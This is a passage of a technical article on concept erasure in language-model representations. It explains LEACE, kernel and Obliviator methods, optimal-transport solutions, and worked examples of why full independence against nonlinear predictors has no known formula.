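# Theoretical obstacles to guaranteeing concept erasure against arbitrary nonlinear adversaries

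## What concept erasure is and what a full guarantee would require

Concept erasure edits a machine-learning model's internal representations so that nobody can predict a chosen attribute, such as a person's gender, from them. A language model turns each text into a long vector of numbers, which usually contains more information about the text and its author than any one application needs. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact formula for erasure against linear predictors, which add up the numbers with fixed weights. Nobody has a comparable formula, or a general guarantee, that covers every kind of predictor. The best recent result, in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), proves complete erasure only for a model that meets certain ideal conditions, which training on a finite sample may not achieve.

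### Representations, erasers and adversaries

A representation X is the vector a model uses to encode one input. For BERT, an older language model used in much of this research, X has 768 numbers. The concept Z is the attribute to remove, usually a label with a few values. An eraser is a function r that maps X to an erased representation R = r(X). An adversary is any predictor trained to recover Z from R. Researchers call an adversary a probe when they use it as a measuring tool.

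The eraser takes only X as input. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) requires this because an eraser that also needed the label Z would be useless on new, unlabeled examples. It also illustrates the usual motive for erasure with a company that screens résumés by machine and may want to be sure that a candidate's gender does not affect the result.

The obvious remedy is to delete the words that reveal gender. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues tried this in *Bias in Bios* (2019), and the dataset they built for it has become the standard test case for concept erasure. It contains 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and covers 28 occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). They took each person's occupation from the first sentence ("Nancy Lee is a registered nurse"), then removed that sentence so that a classifier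 has to predict the occupation from the rest. They took gender from the pronouns, so the labels are binary, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

In occupations where women are common, De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifiers identified the occupation more reliably for women than for men, and where women are rare, less reliably. Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" reduced this gap but did not eliminate it. For the simplest classifier, whose only input is which words occur, the correlation between the gap and the share of women in an occupation fell from 0.85 to 0.74. The researchers compare the deletion to a curtain at an orchestra audition, because other cues to gender remain, such as the sound of the candidate's shoes.

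Concept erasure changes the vectors that represent a text, not the text itself. In the usual experiment, a researcher encodes each biography as a vector, erases gender from the vectors, and trains two new predictors on the result, one for gender and one for profession. The gender score measures leakage, and ideally it matches the score from always guessing the more common gender. The profession score measures utility. With the LEACE formula on BERT vectors, linear probes for gender drop to chance, while profession accuracy falls only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Simai and colleagues, whose eraser and probes are nonlinear, report about 56% for gender, close to chance, and about 74% for profession. These figures describe only the adversaries that researchers trained, and a guarantee would have to cover all others too.

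Erasure can also be used to test whether a model uses the information it holds. A successful probe shows that a concept is present in X, but not that the model relies on it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed removing the concept and measuring whether the model's performance drops. In BERT, a linear probe could tell where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, against 59% for a constant guess, yet removing that information did not reduce the model's word-prediction accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Removing coarse part-of-speech tags cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions left it near 90%.

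The inference is unreliable if the eraser removes more than the concept. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the experiment for grammatical dependency labels in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The original removal method deleted 779 directions and reduced word-prediction accuracy to 9%. But deleting 779 random directions reduced it to 5%, so the drop gives no evidence about grammar. LEACE needed to delete only 41 directions and left accuracy at 87%, compared with 94% for 41 random directions, so one can attribute that difference to the labels.

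Removing too little is the more serious failure here, because the layers that read R are themselves nonlinear. If a model performs as well after linear erasure as before, it may never have used the concept, or it may be reading the concept from what the eraser left behind. Belrose and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they say that a model cannot use what a class of predictors cannot detect, provided that the class is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear erasure is still used despite this limit. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, includes LEACE among the ways to estimate a concept's influence, but only on medical data, where a symptom can be absent, whereas it is less clear what the absence of gender would mean.

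### Guardedness

To say exactly what an eraser has achieved, one has to name the adversaries. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, introduced the definition on which most later work builds, and the LEACE paper generalised it. Fix a class V of predictors and a loss, meaning a penalty for wrong or overconfident answers. R guards Z against V if the best predictor in V does no better than the best constant guess:

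min over η in V of E[loss(η(R), Z)] = min over constants b of E[loss(b, Z)]

Here E is the average over the whole population. Linear guardedness is the case in which V contains all linear predictors, of the form b + WR, and the loss is convex, as the common training losses are. Belrose and colleagues proved that R is linearly guarded exactly when it has the same mean in every concept group or, equivalently, when each coordinate of R has zero covariance with Z. A linear predictor's average output in a group depends only on the group's mean, so if the means are equal, its average output is the same for every group. Under a convex loss, variation around that average cannot reduce the expected loss.

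A guarantee of this kind covers only the predictors in the class V. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) blocked particular nonlinear adversaries but found that the protection did not carry over to different ones. Protection against all of them requires V to contain every possible predictor. If the loss is cross-entropy, which scores the probability that a predictor gave to the true answer, guardedness then means that R and Z are fully independent, so knowing R does not change the probability of any value of Z.

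### Three statements of the same guarantee

Full independence has several equivalent forms, and different parts of the literature work with different ones. Three matter most:

- R and Z are statistically independent.
- Every bounded function of R has zero covariance with Z. (If Z is a label, this means zero covariance with each yes-or-no variable "Z has the value z".)
- The distributions of R in any two concept groups have total variation distance zero. This distance, TV for short, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

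Independence gives zero covariance at once, because any function of R then has the same average in every group. For the step from covariance to TV, take an event A and let f(R) be 1 when R falls in A and 0 otherwise. The covariance of f(R) with "Z has the value z" works out as

P(Z = z) × [P(R in A | Z = z) − P(R in A)]

If this is zero for every value z that occurs, A has the same probability in every group. Since A was arbitrary, the same holds for every event, so TV is zero. R therefore has the same distribution whatever the value of Z, which means R and Z are independent. *Kernel Angle Dependence Measures for Complex Objects* (2022) quotes a textbook theorem of Jacod and Protter by which a smaller class of functions, the bounded continuous ones, is enough to establish independence if they are applied to both variables.

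The covariance form shows how much stronger the full guarantee is than the linear one. For BERT vectors and a two-valued concept, linear guardedness requires 768 equations, one for each coordinate, while full independence requires one for every bounded function of 768 variables. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) builds its eraser on this form and trains it to leave no "witness" functions whose covariance reveals the concept. Full independence is also equivalent to zero mutual information between R and Z, where mutual information is a measure of their dependence.

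TV has the advantage that one can read it as a success rate. Suppose that Z has two equally common values, 0 and 1. Any adversary amounts to a choice of event A: guess 1 if R falls in A, and 0 otherwise. Its accuracy is

1/2 + 1/2 × [P(R in A | Z = 1) − P(R in A | Z = 0)]

and the best choice of A makes the bracket equal to TV. Hence

best accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

With a total variation (TV) distance of 0.1, the best possible adversary reaches 55% accuracy, whatever its architecture or computing power. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) proves the general version, in which the two groups may differ in size and the error is the average of their error rates.

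The averaging matters because plain accuracy can hide a leak when one group is small. Suppose 10% of people have Z = 1, and R is a single bit that equals 1 for 60% of them and for 40% of everyone else. TV is 0.2, so R leaks information about Z. But even among people whose bit is 1, only one in seven has Z = 1, so the best guess is always 0 and no adversary can beat the 90% accuracy of that constant guess.

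TV also limits how unequally a classifier can treat two groups. A yes-or-no classifier built on R outputs yes on some event, so the shares of the two groups that receive a yes can differ by at most TV. If TV is zero, the shares are equal (demographic parity) for every classifier that anyone might later build on R. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) uses this connection, expressed as a covariance. For a two-valued concept, the covariance between prediction and concept is p(1 − p) times the difference in shares, where p is the proportion of people in one group, so the adversary that finds the largest covariance also finds the worst unfairness.

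### Four points that defeat a linear eraser

A small example shows that linear guardedness does not imply full independence. Ravfogel and colleagues draw it as four clusters of data, one in each quadrant of the plane. In a simplified version, each cluster is a single point, X takes each of the four values equally often, and Z is the sign of the product of X's coordinates.

| First coordinate | Second coordinate | Z |
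|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |

The two points with Z = +1 have mean (0, 0), as do the two with Z = −1. The covariance between X and Z is therefore zero in both coordinates, so X is already linearly guarded. LEACE makes the smallest change that achieves linear guardedness, so here it changes nothing and R = X. An adversary that multiplies the two coordinates still recovers Z without error, so TV is at its maximum of 1.

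Even the linear part of the guarantee covers only convex losses, for which no linear predictor beats a constant in this example. But a rule that thresholds a linear score, answering +1 only when the coordinates sum to more than 1, gets three of the four points right. Ravfogel and colleagues recover Z completely with a four-class classifier. It computes a linear score for each quadrant and picks the highest, and the chosen quadrant determines Z.

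In this example, a perfect eraser keeps the first coordinate and discards the second. The first coordinate is +1 half the time in either concept group, so R is independent of Z and preserves one of the two bits in X. Although this map is linear, LEACE does not produce it, because X already satisfies the condition LEACE enforces and changing X would bring no gain under that condition. The remaining bit is enough for a task that needs only the first coordinate, but someone trying to predict the second can only guess.

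### Guarantees that keep something useful

A full guarantee is easy to give if nothing else has to be preserved. The constant map, which sends every X to the same vector, erases gender, race and every other concept so that no adversary can recover them, but it also destroys all other information in X. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* makes the same observation about an eraser that returns random vectors, and examines how much utility can survive perfect erasure. Researchers measure that utility by how little R differs from X, by the mutual information between R and X, or by accuracy on a task such as predicting professions, and the constant map does badly on all three.

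So the guarantee is interesting only if useful information survives the erasure. The problem then splits into four questions, and answering one often leaves the others open.

1. Existence: for a given joint distribution of X and Z, is there any eraser that makes R fully independent of Z and still tells us something useful about X?
2. Computation: if there is one, can anybody find it with a feasible amount of work? Belrose and colleagues conjecture that in general nobody can, unless they know in detail how the data came about.
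3. Verification: given an eraser and a finite sample of its outputs, can anybody confirm that R is independent of Z, when all that a failed probe establishes is that this probe failed?
4. Cost: how much of what R could have said about X, or about a task, does independence force the eraser to give up?

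## Why linear erasure has a formula and full erasure has none known

LEACE is the eraser that makes X linearly guarded while changing it as little as possible, as measured by the mean squared distance E‖r(X) − X‖². Finding it is a matrix problem that linear algebra solves exactly. Full erasure can be posed as minimizing the same distance while requiring r(X) to be fully independent of the concept, but this constraint lacks the properties that make the linear problem solvable.

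### From equal means to a matrix equation

The derivation relies on the equivalence of linear guardedness, equal group means and zero covariance between R and Z. Equal means are sufficient for linear guardedness because the loss is convex, and *LEACE* proves that they are also necessary. To see why they are necessary, take cross-entropy as the loss and start from the best constant guess, which assigns each concept value a probability equal to its overall frequency. Adding a small linear function of R changes the loss at a rate that depends only on the covariance between R and Z. If that covariance is not zero, adding some linear function lowers the loss below that of the constant guess.

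Now suppose the eraser has the form r(x) = Px + b, with a matrix P and a fixed vector b. Code Z as a list of yes-or-no entries, one per concept value, and let C be the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of X and these entries. The covariance between R and Z is then PC, so the whole guarantee is

PC = 0

For BERT vectors and a two-valued concept, linear guardedness thus gives 768 linear equations in the 589,824 entries of P. The quantity to minimize is quadratic in the same entries. Minimizing a quadratic function under linear equations is a textbook problem with an explicit solution.

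To find it, let D = I − P be the part of the map that removes something. The vector b only has to keep the mean of X in place, so the cost is E‖D(X − E[X])‖², and the constraint becomes DC = C. Let S be the covariance matrix of X, and change variables to G = DS^(1/2). The cost is now the sum of the squared entries of G. With W = S^(−1/2), the constraint reads G(WC) = C. This fixes what G does to the columns of WC, where it has to act exactly as S^(1/2) does. In all directions perpendicular to those columns G is free, and the cheapest choice there is zero. So G = S^(1/2)Π, where Π is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the columns of WC, and the eraser is

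r(x) = x − W⁻¹ΠW(x − E[X])

If S has no inverse, the formula uses pseudo-inverses instead. Read from right to left, it subtracts the mean, whitens, projects and unwhitens. Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. The projection picks out the part that correlates with Z, which spans one direction if the concept has two values and at most k − 1 if it has k. Unwhitening returns that part to the original units, and the eraser subtracts it from x.

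A small example shows how whitening reduces the change to X. Let X have two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and let only the first correlate with Z. Projecting without whitening would set the first coordinate to 0, a mean squared change of 1. LEACE replaces it with 0.8 times the second coordinate, which is its best linear prediction from the coordinate that does not correlate with Z. The mean squared change is then 0.36.

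For a concept coded as 0 or 1, C is a single vector c, which points along the difference between the group means, and the formula simplifies. Write ℓ(x) for the best linear prediction of Z from x. Then

r(x) = x − c × (ℓ(x) − E[Z]) / Var ℓ(X)

and the cost is ‖c‖² / Var ℓ(X). LEACE predicts the concept as well as a linear function can, then moves x along the line between the group means in proportion to that prediction.

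### Better predictions, smaller edits

Smaller edits are possible if the eraser doesn't have to take matrix form. *Oracle LEACE*, a post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, lets the eraser use each example's true label. The best edit then replaces X with the residual from an ordinary regression of X on Z, shifted to keep the mean. In the two-valued formula, the label Z replaces ℓ(x). If the two groups are equally common, each moves half the distance between their means, so the means coincide at the midpoint.

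Using the label makes the edit smaller but can add information about the concept to the data. Suppose X is 0 or 1, with equal chances in the group Z = 0 and with chances of 1/4 and 3/4 in an equally large group Z = 1. The best adversary guesses Z from X with 62.5% accuracy. The group means are 0.5 and 0.75, so the oracle eraser adds 0.125 in the first group and subtracts 0.125 in the second. The outputs are now 0.125 and 1.125 for Z = 0, and −0.125 and 0.875 for Z = 1. Both groups have mean 0.625, as linear guardedness requires, but every output reveals the label. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that deep networks trained from scratch on data edited this way often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. LEACE's output cannot contain more information about Z than X does, because it is a function of X alone.

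In another post, EleutherAI derives free-form LEACE, the best eraser that may be any function of X but may not use the label. It still guards only against linear predictors. Let f(x) = E[Z | X = x], which for a 0-or-1 concept is the probability that Z = 1 given x. Since r(X) depends only on X, its covariance with Z equals its covariance with f(X). The problem is therefore the oracle problem with f(X) in place of the label, and regression solves it again:

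r(x) = x − c × (f(x) − E[Z]) / Var f(X)

The function f is the best possible predictor of the concept. Computing this eraser therefore requires first solving the problem that the strongest nonlinear adversary faces, even though the eraser protects only against linear ones. EleutherAI calls this the main difficulty, especially in high dimensions, and suggests estimating f with a neural network.

The three erasers thus use the same formula with different predictions of Z. An example shows how much each one changes the data. Suppose X is a single number drawn from two equally common groups, one with the normal distribution N(0,1) (mean 0, variance 1) and the other with N(2,9) (mean 2, variance 9).

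| Eraser | Prediction of Z in the formula | Variance of the prediction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | best linear prediction | 0.04 | 6 |
| Free-form LEACE | f(x) = P(Z = 1 given x) | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| Oracle LEACE | Z itself | 0.25 | 1 |

With only one coordinate, LEACE has to delete everything, which makes its mean squared change to X equal to 6, the full variance of X. Oracle LEACE and free-form LEACE change X less, but their outputs still contain information about the label. Oracle LEACE shifts both groups to mean 1 but leaves their variances at 1 and 9, so an adversary can guess the wider group whenever R is far from 1. That rule is 74% accurate, only slightly below the best adversary's 78% on the original X. Free-form LEACE moves an input of 10 to about 7.5, where almost no member of the narrow group lands, so that output also reveals the label.

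### What full independence changes

Full independence replaces this finite list of equations with infinitely many, one for every bounded function of R. The number of equations is part of the difficulty, but not the main part. Free-form LEACE optimizes over an infinite-dimensional family of functions and still has a formula, because its constraint is linear in the eraser. If two erasers each have zero covariance with Z, so does their average. The permitted erasers therefore form a flat set, and projection finds the single nearest point in it.

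Independence lacks this property. In the example of the four points (±1, ±1), where Z is the sign of the product of the coordinates, one perfect eraser keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to 0, and another does the reverse. Their average outputs half of X, which reveals Z completely. Both perfect erasers move every point a distance of 1, and no eraser that moves the points less on average achieves independence, even with access to the label. The two solutions are therefore equally good, but the erasers between them are not solutions. Setting derivatives to zero, as one does for LEACE, no longer gives linear equations with one answer.

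The constraint becomes linear again if the eraser may assign each x a probability distribution over outputs instead of a single output. If two such erasers are perfect, tossing a coin to decide which one to apply is also perfect. But the unknown is now a whole distribution for every x. On a finite grid of points, this is a linear program, which standard software solves well, but a grid with only two values per coordinate already has about 10^231 points in BERT's 768 dimensions.

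### Why linear erasure in a kernel's feature space falls short

Kernels are a well-known way to make a linear method nonlinear. A kernel is a similarity score for pairs of inputs that equals the dot product of two longer feature vectors, Φ(x) and Φ(y). A linear function of the features can be a complicated function of x. For kernelized erasure, Ravfogel and colleagues set up a game in this feature space in which one side chooses a projection that removes a direction, and the other trains a linear predictor of the concept on what remains.

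In the four-point example, a quadratic kernel gives x = (x₁, x₂) the features 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂, up to constant factors. Only x₁x₂ correlates with Z, and it equals Z. Linear erasure replaces it with its mean, 0, after which no linear function of the features predicts Z. But x₁ and x₂ are still among the features, so an adversary can multiply them to recover Z exactly.

The same happens with richer kernels. Linear erasure in feature space removes what a linear function of Φ(X) can detect, but the adversary applies a new nonlinear function to the erased features. Akbari and colleagues write that independence would follow only if the erased features were approximately Gaussian. Even that is not quite enough if the features are Gaussian only within each group. After the mean shift in the example above, both groups are exactly Gaussian with the same mean, but an adversary can still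 detect the concept from the difference in their variances.

Users of an erased representation also usually need a vector in the original space, but the erased features may not correspond to one. In the four-point example, such a vector would need x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₁x₂ = 0, which is impossible. Finding an input whose features come close is called the pre-image problem, and Ravfogel and colleagues train a neural network to solve it approximately. The training penalizes both the distance from the erased features and any component that reappears in the removed direction, but a small penalty does not guarantee that the concept has been erased.

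The kernel game has no formula either. Its exact form is non-convex, and evaluating its objective takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, which limits training to a few hundred examples. Ravfogel and colleagues replace the kernel's features with a shorter approximate list and allow weighted mixtures of projections. The game is then convex for one side and concave for the other. These changes make it practical to solve, but the solution still protects only against linear functions of those features.

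### Why Obliviator has to iterate

To cover new nonlinear functions of R, one has to apply the kernel to the eraser's output, not to its input. This is what Akbari and colleagues do in Obliviator. They write the eraser as a neural network r with adjustable weights θ and pose the problem

minimize over θ the maximum over f and g of Cov(f(r(X)), g(Z))

Here f and g range over functions of limited size that the kernels can express. If the kernels are characteristic, meaning rich enough to detect any dependence, a maximum of zero implies that R and Z are independent.

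For a fixed eraser, the inner maximum has a closed form. The best f and g are a leading pair of singular functions, the counterpart for functions of a matrix's singular vectors. Obliviator uses a related quantity that adds up the squares of all the singular values, not just the largest: the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC. From n examples one can estimate it as

HSIC = (1/n²) × trace(K_R H K_Z H)

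where K_R and K_Z contain the kernel values for all pairs of erased representations and all pairs of labels, and H subtracts averages. So the adversary's half of the problem reduces to a matrix calculation.

The difficulty is in K_R, the half that depends on the eraser. With the widely used Gaussian kernel, its entry for examples i and j is exp(−γ‖r(xᵢ) − r(xⱼ)‖²), where γ is a constant. In LEACE, the matrix P simply multiplies the covariance, as PC, but here the weights θ are inside a neural network, which is inside an exponential, in each of n² terms. Setting the derivative to zero gives equations that nobody knows how to solve in general, so θ has to be found by gradient descent, which can end in a poor solution.

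Driving HSIC to zero is not enough, because a constant output achieves it. Akbari and colleagues therefore also reward the eraser for keeping R dependent on the original X, the input to the current round, and the task label Y if there is one. They expect that optimizing these competing goals in a single step would probably work poorly. Since HSIC sums many modes of dependence, the optimizer can drop a weak but useful mode with little penalty.

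Obliviator instead works in rounds. Each round first trains a network to reduce the dependence on Z while retaining the rest. It then solves an eigenvalue problem to find functions of the network's output that correlate strongly with Y and X but have no covariance with any function of Z that the kernel can express. These functions become the input to the next network. With the features fixed, the constraint in the eigenvalue problem is linear, so this step has an exact solution for much the same reason that LEACE does.

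### The exact solution when the label is available

If the eraser may use the label, full independence does have an exact solution, and it comes from research on fair prediction. Independence means that all groups end up with one common distribution, ν. The cheapest way to turn the distribution of group z, written μ_z, into ν has a mean squared cost known as the squared Wasserstein distance, W₂²(μ_z, ν). If p_z is the share of group z, the total cost is

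Σ p_z W₂²(μ_z, ν)

with the sum running over the groups. The best ν is the distribution that minimizes this sum. It is called the Wasserstein barycentre, and it is to distributions what a weighted average is to points. The label breaks the problem into parts: once ν is fixed, each group has its own map, and the maps do not interfere with each other.

Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, proved the result for predictions of a single number. They show that making the best unconstrained predictor's output independent of the group adds exactly the barycentre cost to the squared error, provided that the predictions in each group have a density. Xu and Strohmer (2022), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, extended it to outputs of any finite dimension. Their theorem covers erasure when the quantity to predict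 is X itself. The best unconstrained prediction is then X, so all of the error comes from requiring independence. Newer work on fair regression, such as *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025), still uses the transport description.

In one dimension the maps have an explicit formula, which Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, derived for predictions such as salaries. Let F_z(x) be the share of group z with values up to x, and let Q_z be the inverse function, which returns the value at a given rank. Then

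r(x, z) = Σ p_z′ Q_z′(F_z(x))

where the sum runs over all groups z′. In words, find a person's rank within their own group, look up the salary at that rank in every group, and take the weighted average. Two people with the same rank in different groups receive the same output. Xu and Strohmer illustrate the matching with a group that has the values 1 and 4 and another that has 2 and 3. The optimal matching pairs 1 with 2 and 4 with 3, so if the groups are equally common, both end up with 1.5 and 3.5. LEACE would change nothing here, because both means are already 2.5.

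Gaussian groups allow a nearly explicit solution in any dimension. The barycentre is again Gaussian, its mean is the weighted average of the group means, and each group's map is a matrix followed by a shift. The covariance matrix B of the barycentre solves

B = Σ p_z (B^(1/2) S_z B^(1/2))^(1/2)

where S_z is the covariance matrix of group z. Xu and Strohmer solve this equation by inserting a first guess on the right and repeating. In one dimension it says only that the standard deviation of the barycentre is the weighted average of the groups' standard deviations.

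For the groups N(0,1) and N(2,9), the standard deviations are 1 and 3, so the barycentre is N(1,4). The map for the narrow group is x → 1 + 2x, and the map for the wide group is x → 1 + (2/3)(x − 2). In each group the mean moves by 1 and the standard deviation changes by 1, so the squared distance to the barycentre is 1 + 1 = 2, and the average over the groups is also 2. Shifting the means, which is all that oracle LEACE does, accounts for 1 of this, and making the shapes equal accounts for the other 1. Making the shapes equal lowers the best adversary's accuracy from 74% to 50%. The same split between means and shapes holds for all distributions with finite variances.

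Outside these cases the solution exists but is hard to compute. Xu and Strohmer note that there are no efficient methods for finding the barycentre and its maps in high dimensions. They instead apply the Gaussian formulas to data of any shape, which gives the groups the same mean and covariance. This is optimal for the weaker goal of matching those two quantities, and it defeats methods that use only them. But suppose one group is N(0,1) and the other has its values clustered tightly around −1 and +1. Both have mean 0 and variance of about 1, so the formulas change almost nothing, and an adversary can separate most of the examples by checking how close they are to ±1.

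### Without the label

An eraser that takes only X, without the group label, must give identical inputs the same output. In the Gaussian example, the optimal maps send x = 1 to 3 if it comes from the narrow group and to 1/3 if it comes from the wide one. The eraser has to use one output for both cases, although x = 1 has a 34% probability of coming from the wide group.

Not having the label matters less the better X predicts Z. Suppose someone knows the two optimal maps exactly and has a classifier that infers the label from X with a 1% error rate in each group. Applying the map for the inferred label gives the correct output for at least 99% of each group, so the total variation distance between the groups' outputs is at most 0.02. If the groups are equally common, no adversary can then exceed 51% accuracy. In the Gaussian example, the best classifier has a 22% error rate, so the same argument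 only limits adversaries to about 72% accuracy. Knowing the maps exactly is also a strong assumption in hundreds of dimensions.

A perfect eraser that does not use the label can still exist when the groups overlap. In the Gaussian example, the event X < −1 has the same probability, 16%, in both groups, so an output that depends only on whether X is below −1 is independent of Z. If the eraser's two outputs are the average values of X on either side of −1, its mean squared error is about 4.2, compared with 6 for a constant output. No perfect eraser that depends only on X can have an error below 2.5, the error of free-form LEACE, because independence implies zero covariance. The optimum is therefore between 2.5 and 4.2, but the barycentre formula does not give it.

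Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, studied this situation for two groups and predictions of a single number Y. They prove under mild assumptions that the best independent prediction depends on x through two quantities. One is the best unconstrained prediction, E[Y | X = x]. The other is, up to scale, the contrast

P(Z = 1 | X = x)/p₁ − P(Z = 2 | X = x)/p₂

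where 1 and 2 are the two groups. This contrast is an estimate of the missing label. The eraser in free-form LEACE needed the same information, so the label returns through inference whether the goal is zero covariance or full independence. An optimal transport problem still characterizes the solution, but Divol and Gaucher note that there is no explicit formula comparable to the one with ranks. The solution also loses a property that the rank formula has: it can reverse the order of two people in the same group.

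### Whether a formula is impossible

No general formula is known, but nobody has proved that one cannot exist. Akbari and colleagues state without proof that their nested problem has no closed-form solution. Divol and Gaucher make their remark when comparing two theorems, and it is not an impossibility result either. *LEACE* only conjectures that erasure against all nonlinear adversaries is intractable in general. An impossibility proof would first have to specify which operations count as a formula, since even the one-dimensional solution relies on ranks and quantiles that may have no simple expression.

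However, a formula for the best full eraser cannot rely only on LEACE's inputs, which are the means and covariances of X and Z. Suppose X is again one of the four points (±1, ±1), and Z is either the sign of the product of X's coordinates or the result of a fair coin toss independent of X. The means and covariances are the same in both cases, so any such formula would return the same eraser. For the coin toss, the best eraser leaves X unchanged, but leaving X unchanged in the product case reveals Z completely.

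## Concepts that escape every limited class of adversaries

A formula that also used averages of cubes or higher powers would have the same problem as one limited to means and covariances, because some concepts would not affect those averages either.

### A label that no quadratic predictor detects

Let X be an integer from 0 to 7, with all eight equally likely, and let Z be the group it belongs to:

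| Group | Members | Sum | Sum of squares | Sum of cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 3, 5, 6 | 14 | 70 | 368 |
| Second | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 14 | 70 | 416 |

The equal-means theorem in *LEACE*, applied to the pair (x, x²) instead of x alone, implies that no quadratic predictor of Z has a lower expected squared loss than the best constant guess. A cubic predictor does better because the groups' sums of cubes differ. A lookup table that stores the group of each integer always predicts Z correctly.

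The label Z is the parity of the binary digits. The first group contains the integers with an even number of ones, such as 3 (011), and the second contains those with an odd number, such as 4 (100). Write x = 4a + 2b + c, where a, b and c are the digits. In each group, any two digits take each of their four combinations exactly once, so Z is independent of any two digits. The expansion of x² has only terms with one or two digits, so the average of x² is the same in both groups. The expansion of x³ also has the term 48abc, which is nonzero only for 7 and accounts for the whole difference between 368 and 416.

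The four-point example is the two-digit case of a construction that can match any number of powers. Split the integers from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 into two groups by whether their binary form has an even or odd number of 1s, and the groups have equal sums for every power up to n − 1. With ten digits, this gives 1,024 integers in two groups that no polynomial of degree nine or lower can separate under squared loss.

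Even for the eight integers, a test's result depends on the loss as well as the class of predictors. The last column below gives the best accuracy of a rule that predicts one group where the polynomial is positive and the other where it is negative.

| Degree of polynomial | Squared error removed | Best threshold accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5 of 8 |
| 2 | 0% | 6 of 8 |
| 3 | 48% | 7 of 8 |
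| 5 | 66% | 8 of 8 |
| 7 (equivalent to a lookup table) | 100% | 8 of 8 |

The quadratic rule, for instance, names the second group for the integers 1 to 4 and the first group for the rest.

The same construction works for any m statistics, not only powers. Given more than m + 1 points, we can find weights, not all zero, that sum to zero and make the weighted sum of each statistic zero, because these conditions are m + 1 linear equations in more than m + 1 unknowns. The points with positive weights form one group and those with negative weights form the other, with each point's probability in its group proportional to the size of its weight. The groups have the same average for all m statistics but share no points, so a lookup table separates them perfectly. Random labels give a similar example for neural networks of a fixed size. If we label enough points by coin tosses, no network of that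 size can predict the labels much better than chance across the whole set.

Someone who knows the parity rule can erase the label by replacing 0 and 1 with 0.5, 2 and 3 with 2.5, and so on, which moves each integer by only one half. Each of the four outputs then occurs once in each group, so R is fully independent of Z. Someone who tests only with quadratic predictors under squared loss would see no reason to edit anything.

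Frigyik and Gupta (2011), in *Bounds on the Bayes Error Given Moments*, studied how much such averages reveal about the Bayes error, the lowest error rate of any predictor. They showed that if two equally common groups have different means and nothing else is known about them, the Bayes error can still be arbitrarily close to 50%. They left open how small it can be when the first n moments are fixed. The parity groups settle a special case, since the error can be zero for any n when the fixed moments are those of the parity groups. Moments are therefore a poor measure of leakage, which they can overstate or understate.

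### Classifiers that pass on an erased concept

A guarantee against a limited class of adversaries can also fail when an adversary uses two members of that class in sequence. Ravfogel and colleagues showed this for log-linear models, which compute a linear score for each label, then exponentiate and normalise the scores to get probabilities.

In the example with one cluster per quadrant, no single log-linear model predicts Z better than a constant guess, but two in sequence can recover it. The first is a four-class model that predicts the quadrant, with weight vectors α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1). At the point (1, 1), its scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0, so with α = 5 it assigns more than 99.9% probability to the correct quadrant. The second model takes only the chosen quadrant as input and can assign one value of Z to the first and third quadrants and the other value to the second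 and fourth.

The construction works for any number of flat boundaries through the origin, provided that Z is constant within each region between them. Each boundary has a perpendicular vector. The weight vector for a region's class is the sum of these vectors, each with a plus sign if the region lies on the positive side of that boundary and a minus sign otherwise. For a point inside a region, the correct class scores higher than any other class, because every boundary between that region and the other class's region adds a positive amount to the difference in scores.

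A linear layer on top of erased vectors, such as a language model's output layer, produces scores that carry no linear information about Z. But choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step, and it is enough to recover the concept. Earlier work had assumed that such a layer could not recover it.

With only two classes, the guarantee does hold under some assumptions. Ravfogel and colleagues considered models that output one of just two probabilities, depending on which side of a boundary the input falls. Applying one such model to the output of another gives a model of the same kind, so the second can't recover anything that a single model couldn't. They also proved that if the two concept groups are equally common and no linear classifier's accuracy beats guessing by more than ε, then the rates at which any linear yes-or-no classifier outputs yes for the two groups differ by at most 2ε.

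Both cases were tested on BERT vectors of biographies, after a linear method had removed gender so well that log-linear probes scored at most 2% above the majority guess. Two log-linear stages were then trained together to recover gender through an intermediate label. With four to eight intermediate classes, the recovery was almost complete. However, these classifiers were trained to reveal gender, and their intermediate labels did not correspond to professions. In the two-class experiments, classifiers trained to predict professions leaked much less than classifiers trained to reveal gender. The near-complete recovery therefore shows that a downstream model could leak gender, but not that ordinary models leak it to this extent.

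### Maps that keep inputs distinct

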